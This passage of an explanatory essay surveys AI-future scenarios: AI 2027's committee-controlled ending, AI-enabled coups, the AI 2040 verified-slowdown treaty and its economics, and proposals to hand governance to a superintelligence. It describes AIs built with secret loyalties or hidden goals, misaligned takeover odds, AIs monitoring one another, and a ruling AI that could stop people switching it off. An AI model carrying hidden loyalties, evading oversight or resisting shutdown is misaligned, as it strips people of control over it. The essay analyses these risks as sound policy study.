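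They discuss whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but mostly avoid answering, even though aligning an AI to humanity as a whole would require an answer. Safer-4 seems to assume one anyway, since it tells DeepCent's AI that it will one day help fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies. In 2030 the superintelligences arrange a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections. Countries join a world government under obvious American control, so for most of the world's population the hopeful ending depends on the goodwill of a government they didn't elect.

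### Coups without accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Once AI surpassed the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems, the group would no longer need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. The paper identifies three dangers.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or company head could replace staff with AI that obeys only them.
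- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build an AI that appears to serve the public but really serves its maker, in a way that is hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves, so that nobody else could match their plans or defend against them.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. It warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

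If the Spec openly tells the AI to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* suggests that this probably wouldn't be illegal, so an AI trained to obey the law might do it. Once the newer AI runs the army's drones and the government's offices, he could take power whenever he liked.

Better alignment makes a coup easier in one way. Some of the committee's would-be dictators hold back because they fear the AI might betray them, and reliable alignment would remove that fear. But a coup with unreliable AI could be even worse, because the plotters would have to give the AI weapons and authority while keeping most people from checking it, and they might end up handing it power.

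*AI 2027* also describes safeguards, most of which would change whom or what the AI obeys. Developers could train it to follow the law instead of a particular person, and could test military systems thoroughly to make sure they wouldn't help with a coup. If lawyers disagreed about who was legally in charge, military AI could stay out of the dispute and let human soldiers handle it. AI that helps build other AI could refuse to secretly change its successors' goals. Governments could give rival groups access to the same abilities, and require many people to watch any use of the most dangerous ones.

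These measures have a good chance of stopping a crude coup, in which a president orders drones to surround parliament. They are weaker against someone who changes the law first, because an AI that obeys the law would then obey the new one. Leaving a crisis to human soldiers works only if there are enough of them and their weapons are still effective.

Secret loyalties may be easier to prevent than they seem, because methods that reveal an AI's hidden goals should also reveal whom it secretly serves. In the story, Safer-1's readable reasoning makes sleeper agents much harder to disguise. But if the company's leaders planted the loyalty, they could also control the inspection. Outside evaluators, like those Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic, would be a better check, provided the leaders couldn't choose or dismiss them.

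The hardest problem is that the slowdown gives a small group exclusive access to the strongest AI. Before October 2027, several American companies have strong AI, so anyone plotting to seize power from inside one of them would face rivals with comparable systems. Moving most of the other companies' computing power to OpenBrain gives it more time to work on alignment, but leaves fewer than two dozen people in charge of half the world's AI computing. A slowdown that applied the same limits to several companies would avoid some of this danger, though governments would have to inspect each one.

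In the 2028 election, the committee gives both main candidates equal help from the AI, partly out of principle and partly because members might otherwise alert the press. *AI 2027* leaves open what happens afterwards. If the members disagree, some may turn to Congress, which could take control as long as the AI doesn't fight for one side. If they stick together, they could probably keep power permanently. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible, but expect that the members would already have settled their conflict in 2028, while voters at town hall meetings were still asking who controlled the AI.

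## AI 2040: superintelligence delayed by agreement

In AI 2027's hopeful ending, researchers have only a few months to align their AI, and a small committee ends up in charge of it. In July 2026 much of the same team published *AI 2040*, a plan meant to avoid both problems. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, make nearly all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post by the AI Futures Project, the research nonprofit that Kokotajlo heads.

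AI 2040 recommends the deal, which it calls Plan A, and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it, though its authors don't expect them to. A reader can therefore support the deal without accepting the growth forecasts, or accept the forecasts and think the deal has no chance of being adopted.

*AI 2040* is written as a story because its writers think most policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. But a critic who helped improve the drafts complains that readers can't tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism (Mowshowitz, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*).

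### How the deal works

The plan regulates chips because they are much harder to hide than software. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and only a handful of factories make them. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), in the first year the largest owners of AI chips declare what they have bought and sold, and inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That is equivalent to about 2,800 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones for customers. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

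Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and says a secret effort using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A rule of thumb in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, who led the project, makes this plausible. Larsen estimates that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building better AI) takes about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the rule holds at 1.5 per cent, an explosion that would have taken one year would take about 26, or 10 to 44 across his range.

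But a secret project could also read everyone else's published research, steal a finished model, or train its own on a better model's answers. Larsen lists the last two as open problems, and says the plan depends to some extent on countries eventually agreeing whether theft is preventable.

Training restarts in 2030 under four principles.

- **Buy time.** Governments slow progress whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
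- **Publish the research.** Anyone can see how companies train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. This makes it much harder to build in a secret loyalty.
- **Spread AI widely.** Kokotajlo expects this to follow mostly from the other two, since slow leaders with no secrets are easy to catch.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the world should return to roughly where it was before.

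The last principle is the hardest to satisfy. Companies keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal failed, the race would resume with far more computing power. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, calls this build-up "dry tinder". Under Larsen's rule, ten times the computing power would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to two months. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows more than 200-fold, from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s at the time of the first declarations to 60 billion in 2034. If the rule held that far, which is doubtful, the explosion would take about a week.

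AI 2040 proposes enforcing the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction". China and the United States each build their new data centres where the other could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States would try to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed, so neither side could gain by cheating.

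Canadians might not agree to host thousands of Chinese data centres put there because they make an easy target, though Mowshowitz thinks they would if the money were good enough. A deeper problem is that if AI and robots perform most of the world's work by then, destroying the computers would shut down much of the economy, including services that people's lives depend on. That should make governments reluctant to break the deal, but also to carry out the threat that enforces it.

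*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each side would watch and threaten the other but has no real procedure for making decisions, such as what to do when American inspectors consider a new model safe and Chinese inspectors don't. The two governments would face this question every time they considered raising the limit.

In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and governments stop it from getting more capable. Companies keep these systems in sealed data centres and use them for alignment research, with models from rival developers monitoring one another. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do it in a few years if they are honest. Building the first honest AI researchers is therefore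 much of the problem. Nate Soares, who favours a complete halt, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. The plan lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but governments would have to recognise that it is still unsolved.

### Growth, jobs and the dividend

The economic forecast is the most extreme part of the scenario. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the launch post. That requires average growth of 70 per cent a year. Hamamoto gives these figures from the October 2026 version, in 2025 dollars.

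| Year | Work and output | Yearly dividend per American adult | Average dividend elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Output grows about 50 per cent; AI and robots do 20 per cent of work, by value | $45,000 | $1,200 |
| 2033 | 52 per cent of people have jobs | Rising | Rising |
| 2035 | AI and robots do 85 per cent of work, by value | About $1 million | $9,000 |
| 2038 | 17 per cent of people have jobs | Rising | Not given |

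By 2040, nobody in the United States has an income below $10 million.

Accounts of the job losses differ. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticised a fall in employment to 12 per cent. Employment could hardly rise from 8 per cent in 2037 to 17 per cent in 2038, so these figures probably come from different versions or measure different things. The dividend figures have changed too. Alexander gave $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6 million for 2035. In every version, most adults have no job by the late 2030s.

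Incomes in America can rise while jobs disappear because everyone there receives the dividend. If half of all adults get $1 million a year without working, the median income is at least $1 million, whatever happens to wages. The same reasoning doesn't work for the world. AI 2040 says in a footnote that the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold, but an average can rise that much while most people gain far less. Most people live outside the United States, where the dividend in 2035 averages less than 1 per cent of the American one. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair.

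The money comes from fees that companies pay for chip and robot permits. Governments limit computing power to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Suppose a chip costs $1 a day to build and run but does work worth $10. Without a limit, companies would keep adding chips until competition pushed the price of that work towards $1, and customers would get most of the benefit. If governments limit the number of chips, customers keep paying close to $10, and the government can charge almost $9 for the permit. The slowdown therefore creates a source of revenue that is missing from Musk's forecasts and OpenAI's proposals. But that revenue would shrink if governments lifted the limit, so a government that depends on it has a reason to keep the limit for longer than safety requires.

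The sums are at least consistent with one another. If American output is $35 trillion in 2031, grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and 85 per cent in 2033, and then doubles in each of the next two years, it reaches about $390 trillion in 2035. Paying 250 million adults would take 21 per cent of output in 2032 and 64 per cent in 2035. Permit revenue from some of the most powerful companies in history would then have to equal nearly two-thirds of the country's income.

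Many economists reject the growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect an explosion in what AI can do, but they call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 or 5 per cent more reasonable. Pethokoukis suspects that 50 per cent growth in a single year is "science fantasy". Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that critics also dispute how much automated research would speed up progress and how quickly businesses would adopt the results.

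Mowshowitz thinks the plan would still work with a much weaker economic boom. That seems right about the treaty, because dangerous AI would call for caution even if the economy grew by only 5 per cent. But the dividend depends on a stronger boom, because at 5 per cent growth the first payment of $45,000 would take about 30 per cent of output, and $1 million would be impossible. People would also keep more of their jobs in that case, so they would need the money less.

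### What the authors say has to go right

"AI 2040" is open about how much it assumes. Alexander explains that America makes good decisions because the story requires it to, while other countries behave as one would expect and cheat when it benefits them. China accepts the agreement because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie is an improvement. The scenario also assumes that engineers need a year or two to finish the devices that check what a data centre is doing, that few chips can stay hidden, and that nobody can steal the best models. The regulator has to be competent and resist capture by the industry, and Larsen says the team is especially uncertain about this area. The AI systems of the mid-2030s have to stay under control while they work on alignment, and that work has to succeed.

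The deal also has to last for more than a decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted little more than two years. Kokotajlo prefers to compare the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly despite distrusting each other. But the two countries had a common enemy, and their alliance ended soon after they defeated it.

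The table gives estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, of how Plan A and the alternatives would turn out if the United States attempted each one from early 2029. The last column shows the range of five authors' odds that each plan will be the one that happens.

| Plan | No takeover by misaligned AI | A great future | Odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
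| B: sabotage China, use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Rodriguez and Cox give slightly better odds for Plan A, 5 to 20 per cent. The authors also have some sympathy for Plan S, an indefinite halt, but expect it to collapse within about a decade and to produce less alignment research in the meantime.

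Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact numbers. His co-authors' estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C range from about 20 to 70 per cent. They all favour Plan A, so it is unsurprising that it comes first, but a 28 per cent chance of losing control to machines is an unusually high risk for advocates to assign to their own plan.

### Five steps at 70 per cent

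Marius Hobbhahn thinks the plan is good, but admits that his first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right". For example, the plan might need five things to happen: America proposes a deal, China accepts it, inspectors can verify it, it lasts, and researchers solve alignment in time. If each has a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent.

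The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the words "given that the earlier ones did". In practice, people tend to estimate each step separately, settle on about 70 per cent, and multiply, which is a mistake if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a frightening accident makes governments take AI seriously. If it happens, each step has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, and if it doesn't, each has a 32.5 per cent chance. Each step's overall chance is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is 47 per cent, because the accident that makes China more likely to sign also makes the deal more likely to last.

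People can also repair failures. A president who turns the deal down in 2029 may accept it in 2030, and inspectors who miss a data centre may find it the next year. If governments can fix half of all failures in time, each step's chance of success rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and the chance that every step succeeds rises from 17 to 44 per cent.

The five steps are only one route to a good result. If some other approach succeeds in a quarter of the cases where the plan fails, the overall chance of a good result is 38 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that it may be better to regulate American companies first and then invite China to follow, so that the early steps would not need China's agreement. Soares thinks that even a failing Plan A could give leaders the evidence they need to halt completely. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, argues that verification and openness would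 help a great deal even if governments did the rest badly.

None of this means that 17 per cent is too low in general. A list of five steps may leave out many others. The plan has little time for repairs, and a common cause can make every step fail at once. A failed attempt could even be worse than none if the deal collapsed after ten years of building data centres. Mowshowitz fairly allows the plan some room to recover or change course, "but not unlimited room".

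Someone deciding whether to support the plan needs to know how much that support would improve the odds, which the product doesn't measure. On Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by about a third of a point. That can be worth a lot of effort even if the plan will probably never happen. A critic can rebut this argument only by showing that the effort would do more good elsewhere or that a half-finished Plan A is dangerous.

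### The politics at the end of 2026

The plan needs an agreement between the United States and China, and nothing signed so far comes close to one. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China had not. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

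American legislation is moving faster, though Congress has passed nothing yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each set up a regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Plan A, since it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in 2027, they would start in late 2028 or 2029, about when the president in the scenario needs them.

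American chip controls could both help and hinder the agreement in Plan A. Since 19 November, companies have needed an American licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To enforce this rule, America must find out where the chips are and who uses them, which Plan A also requires. But under Plan A, China would open its data centres to the country that is trying to deny it chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses this access entirely. If China is falling behind, it may want a deal more, as Plan A assumes, or it may conclude that America would never honour one.

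AI companies can't easily slow down together without a law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A limit imposed by Congress would avoid much of this problem because each company would be obeying the law instead of a pact with its rivals.

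Kokotajlo's requests have become more modest. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, he asked for more openness and for companies to use about 10 per cent of their computing power for AI research instead of about half. By Larsen's rule, a fivefold cut would make an intelligence explosion take about three and a half times as long. Congress could require the cut without China's agreement, and Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that it would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The delay would be a few years at most, well short of the decade in the scenario.

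### The price of waiting

Even a successful delay has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Alexander adds that the longer the world waits, the greater the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and the cheaper it becomes to train a dangerous AI in secret. He thinks the delay should last decades at most because of these risks.

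The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Kokotajlo compares building superintelligence, even under Plan A, to playing Russian roulette with everyone, whereas Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive will die of something. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. If only years of life count, building it immediately is better than never building it as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

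That figure depends on two assumptions. First, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so the only loss from extinction is the years they would still have lived. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept far less risk. Second, he compares acting now with never acting, which hardly anyone proposes. When he adds safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting is often worthwhile. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

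In this framework, someone who counts only existing people should still prefer Plan A if Lifland is right about the risks. Racing gives a 25 per cent chance of avoiding takeover, or an average of 350 years of life if avoiding it means living for 1,400. Plan A raises the chance to 72 per cent, but at present death rates about 8 per cent of people would die during the ten-year delay, so the average is about 930 years. The choice depends less on Bostrom's ethics than on how much the delay reduces the risk. If waiting only cut the chance of a takeover from 20 to 15 per cent, racing would give a slightly higher average.

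The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and society has to choose when to stop using it. The best moment is when

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g*/*δ*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming *c*, *u*′(*c*) is the satisfaction from a little more, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. The left side measures how much a year of life is worth in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6. It rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk.

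How long society should run AI depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of consumption is equally welcome, society should run AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its appeal somewhat faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 per cent. In that case, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-time extinction risk of no more than 14 per cent. If AI also lengthens lives, people accept much more risk, because an ordinary death is as final for them as extinction.

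Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance and ask what a typical person who weighed all of them would choose. That person would spend a great deal to make extinction less likely, and in some cases would prefer not to build transformative AI at all. Their conclusion depends largely on treating extinction as a loss that growth can't make up for, since extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. It also assumes that money spent on safety reduces the risk.

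Under Plan A, governments could keep AI at the level of human experts for years and have it work on cancer while alignment research continues. If that work halved death rates from 2035, the share of people dying during the ten-year delay would fall from about 8 to 6 per cent. Alexander imagines cancer cures in 2035, five years before superintelligence. Most of the benefits lost to the delay would then be those that only a superintelligence could provide. But the pause is also dangerous, because a billion expert-level AI systems would have to stay under control throughout. Kokotajlo still sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if governments follow the plan.

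## A superintelligence that governs on humanity's behalf

AI 2040 delays superintelligence but leaves open who should be in charge once it exists. One answer is for people to hand authority to the superintelligence itself, which people in the AI industry call a "handover". In this vision, the AI is wiser than any government and has people's wellbeing as its goal, and they live better under it than they ever did under human rule. Unlike the AI in AI 2027's hopeful ending, which obeys a small committee, this AI is meant to serve everyone and takes no orders from people.

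### Kind rulers in fiction and thought experiment

The best-known example is the Culture, a civilisation in a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks began in 1987. AIs called Minds run its ships, habitats and economy. The Culture has no money and hardly any laws, its people live for centuries, and anyone may leave. Banks wrote in 1994 that its citizens, human and machine, can call a vote on any issue. But voting offers limited protection against rulers who can predict and steer the voters. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game player into a dangerous mission, and the ending reveals that it was working for the secret service that recruited him. Amodei ends his 2024 essay by discussing this novel and describes the Culture's principles as similar to his own.

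In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that everyone knows is in charge. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as religion, art or pleasure, and people can move between them. It forbids everyone to harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own rules. Most people are content. Some would like a say in where society is going, but they keep quiet because nobody could resist the AI.

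The "protector god" stays hidden and helps people only in ways that let them go on feeling in control, and many of them doubt that it exists. It has to allow some suffering it could prevent, because curing every disease overnight would reveal its existence. This arrangement is better than the dictatorship for people who only want to feel in control, but worse for people who want to be in control, since they have lost control without knowing it.

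Banks and Tegmark can declare that the AI rulers in their scenarios are kind, but a developer would have to specify what a kind AI should do, including when people want different things.

### What people would wish if they knew more

In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want after a good deal of learning and growing up. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. An AI that followed Fred's decision would give him an empty box. Yudkowsky wants the AI to follow Fred's volition, which is box B because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

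To find a person's volition, the AI would model their mind and predict the effect of four changes.

- **They know more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They think faster.** Given an extra week, they find a simpler way to get what they want.
- **They are more like the people they wish they were.** If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI disregards the wish to kill.
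- **They have grown up further together.** The AI includes the influence people have on one another, instead of predicting what each would become alone in a cell.

Such predictions can go wrong, so Yudkowsky names three quantities for the AI to track. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they were offered one but complain if they weren't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

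A wish is coherent if many of these extrapolated people strongly agree on it, their views are predictable and consistent, and few strongly object. A mild, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity could therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if the AI multiplied numbers by strength of feeling, the minority would win if its members cared more than six times as much.

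Objections also count for more than support, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose our distant future selves will probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

When people's wishes conflict, the AI mostly refrains from acting. If the answer depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, it leaves the options open and waits. If the wishes are too chaotic to yield any answer, it calls a programmer or shuts down, and the project fails visibly and safely.

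The procedure is meant only as a starting point. Its main purpose is to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Yudkowsky expects people to go back to voting directly once they are wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. While writing, he came to fear that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove, and he suggested letting a strong enough agreement rewrite the process entirely. The meaning of "coherent" is therefore less settled than it appears from the definition.

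LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the procedure, that it would be extremely hard to build and that human values may not converge. Language models have made it easier to imagine a machine that predicts what people will say. Researchers can check a prediction of someone's current opinion by asking the person, but nobody can check a prediction of what that person would think after fifty years of reflection.

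### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive and give the programmers no extra weight. Animals, future generations and AI systems would count only as far as living people's extrapolated selves cared about them. Those selves might, for example, vote to make chimpanzees citizens.

He considers giving each person a separate AI-granted wish instead, but rejects it as a first step. Separate individuals could not change the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective process could still decide later to let individuals go their own way. Separate wishes would also be a problem for infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might turn the child into something its parents would find horrifying.

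The most disputed feature of Yudkowsky's proposal is that it has no built-in rights. He admits that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they could vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He replies that any list of rights has to come from somebody, and that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. People once considered slavery normal, and we may be just as mistaken about something we do every day.

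This reply is incomplete, because a list with three bad rights could still be safer than no list if the other seven included a right not to be killed or disenfranchised. Yudkowsky suggests that a "Last Judge" could replace the list. This broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off before the final launch, but could never steer it. Someone from 1800, shown the world of 2000, might have rejected it because of interracial marriage. A judge today could make the same kind of error, although a mistaken "no" would at least leave people where they were.

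An early response, *SIAI CV critique*, predicts that the American government would take over any such project once it understood what the technology meant for national security. Even the most careful method of finding out what everyone wishes would not help if whoever controls the computers ran a different program.

### Two laws on enhancing children

Suppose two communities share a country. The northern community, with 60 per cent of the population, wants parents to be free to raise their children's intelligence genetically. The southern community wants a ban. The table gives made-up scores from 0 to 10 for how well each outcome suits each side, on the assumption that a point means the same to everybody.

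| Law | North (60%) | South (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement allowed everywhere | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Enhancement banned everywhere | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Only protection from disease allowed, everywhere | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Each community makes its own law | 9 | 4 | 7.0 |

Majority rule allows enhancement everywhere, and the south gets nothing. The result would be the same if the north had 51 per cent of the people, or if the southerners cared ten times as much.

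The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail, and it favours the side that would do better in that case. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over failure. If failure means a violent conflict worth 1 point to each side, the compromise on disease scores 5 × 6 = 30 and separate laws score 8 × 3 = 24, so the compromise is chosen. If failure means a vote, the north gets its 10 points anyway and has no reason to bargain.

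Separate jurisdictions have the highest average in this example. The south scores only 4 because enhanced northerners will compete with its children for jobs, and because many southerners think the practice is wrong wherever it happens. If competition drove the south's score down to 1, the average would fall to 5.8, below the average for majority rule. Separation also does little for the children, who can move north or south as adults but can't undo their parents' choice of embryo.

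Yudkowsky's AI would start by finding out how much of the dispute rests on mistakes. If southerners oppose enhancement because they wrongly think it causes cancer, they may drop their objection once they know more. If they believe parents should accept a child as it comes, more knowledge may not change their minds. The strong opposition of 40 per cent would then presumably stop the AI from imposing either law. The two communities would again have to vote, bargain or separate, and if the AI stayed out of it, the stronger side would have the advantage.

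### One wish or many arrangements

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect stubborn disagreements like this to be normal. They are mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, writing in their own names. They think much alignment work relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one ethics. They consider the axiom optional and doubtful, because many disagreements persist however much people learn. They give coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the approach they reject.

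Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, without agreeing on values. Someone who loses a lawsuit may obey the ruling because the procedure seemed fair, because the state would force them to, or because obeying is easier. Leibo and colleagues would therefore replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?" They want AI that behaves as its setting requires, that communities can adapt to their own norms, and that keeps changing as those norms change. They also want authority spread over many centres instead of one.

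This is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, whose AI is supposed to act only where people's wishes converge. The deeper disagreement is about whether a prediction of what people would want may overrule what they actually say. Yudkowsky thinks an AI following extrapolated wishes shouldn't display its reasoning, because people ought to work out their own philosophies. Unlike the loser of a lawsuit, someone overruled by their own extrapolated wishes could not read the reasoning or appeal.

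The usual reply to pluralists is that some decisions bind everyone. If one community builds an uncontrolled superintelligence or an engineered plague, the others can't opt out of the consequences. Even Tegmark's dictator, which allows separate sectors, enforces a few universal bans for this reason. Leibo and colleagues partly concede the point, accepting that coexistence often relies on widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes. One of their own examples of a law that works without everyone's agreement is the federal enforcement of desegregation in American schools, where a central authority overrode local norms.

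Yudkowsky also says he would want to live under a small set of universal rules that people can understand, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about who should write those rules. Treaties are slow, and one country can block them, which could be fatal if the threat is an engineered plague. But a bad treaty is easier to get out of than a bad ruling by a superintelligence. How much harm a bad ruling would do depends partly on whether only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one.

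### Can people who want control give it up?

Jakub Growiec, co-author of *The Economics of p(doom)*, took up this question in a January 2026 essay. He starts from the premise that people seek control, which is plausible because control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal, such as getting food, safety or love. He then argues that humanity has a considered wish about its future, much as Yudkowsky supposes, but that nobody can fully know it. He concludes that developers shouldn't build a fixed doctrine into a superintelligence. An AI told to maximise happiness, for instance, would keep doing so even if people would, on reflection, have wanted something else as well.

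The first premise makes it hard to see how people could approve of any AI ruler, however open-minded. Whether they could depends on why they want control. If they want it as a means to health and safety, they could sensibly give it to an AI that provides more of both, just as a patient accepts an anaesthetic. But if they want control for its own sake, no amount of good government makes up for losing it.

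Most individuals have very little control over humanity's direction today, so in the Culture they might gain far more say over their own health, time and home than they would lose over world affairs. But humanity as a whole would lose the ability to notice that its ruler has gone wrong and replace it, which is a more important loss.

People who want control might endorse a handover they can reverse. They already give control to pilots and central banks, and take it back when they are dissatisfied. A permanent handover is much harder to justify on Growiec's premises. If nobody fully knows what humanity would want on reflection, nobody can be sure that this includes permanent rule by an AI, and finding out after the handover would be too late.

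A handover would be hard to keep reversible. After fifty years, nobody may know how to run a country without the AI. An AI that can stop anyone from building a rival can probably also stop anyone from switching it off. Growiec himself considers a scenario in which people first give up some control voluntarily, and the loss of control then suddenly becomes permanent and forced.

Giving an AI no doctrine isn't neutral either, because it still has to act on some basis while it waits to learn what people want. Yudkowsky acknowledges of his own plan that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

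### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said insiders agree that this is inevitable but not that it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject the consensus. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

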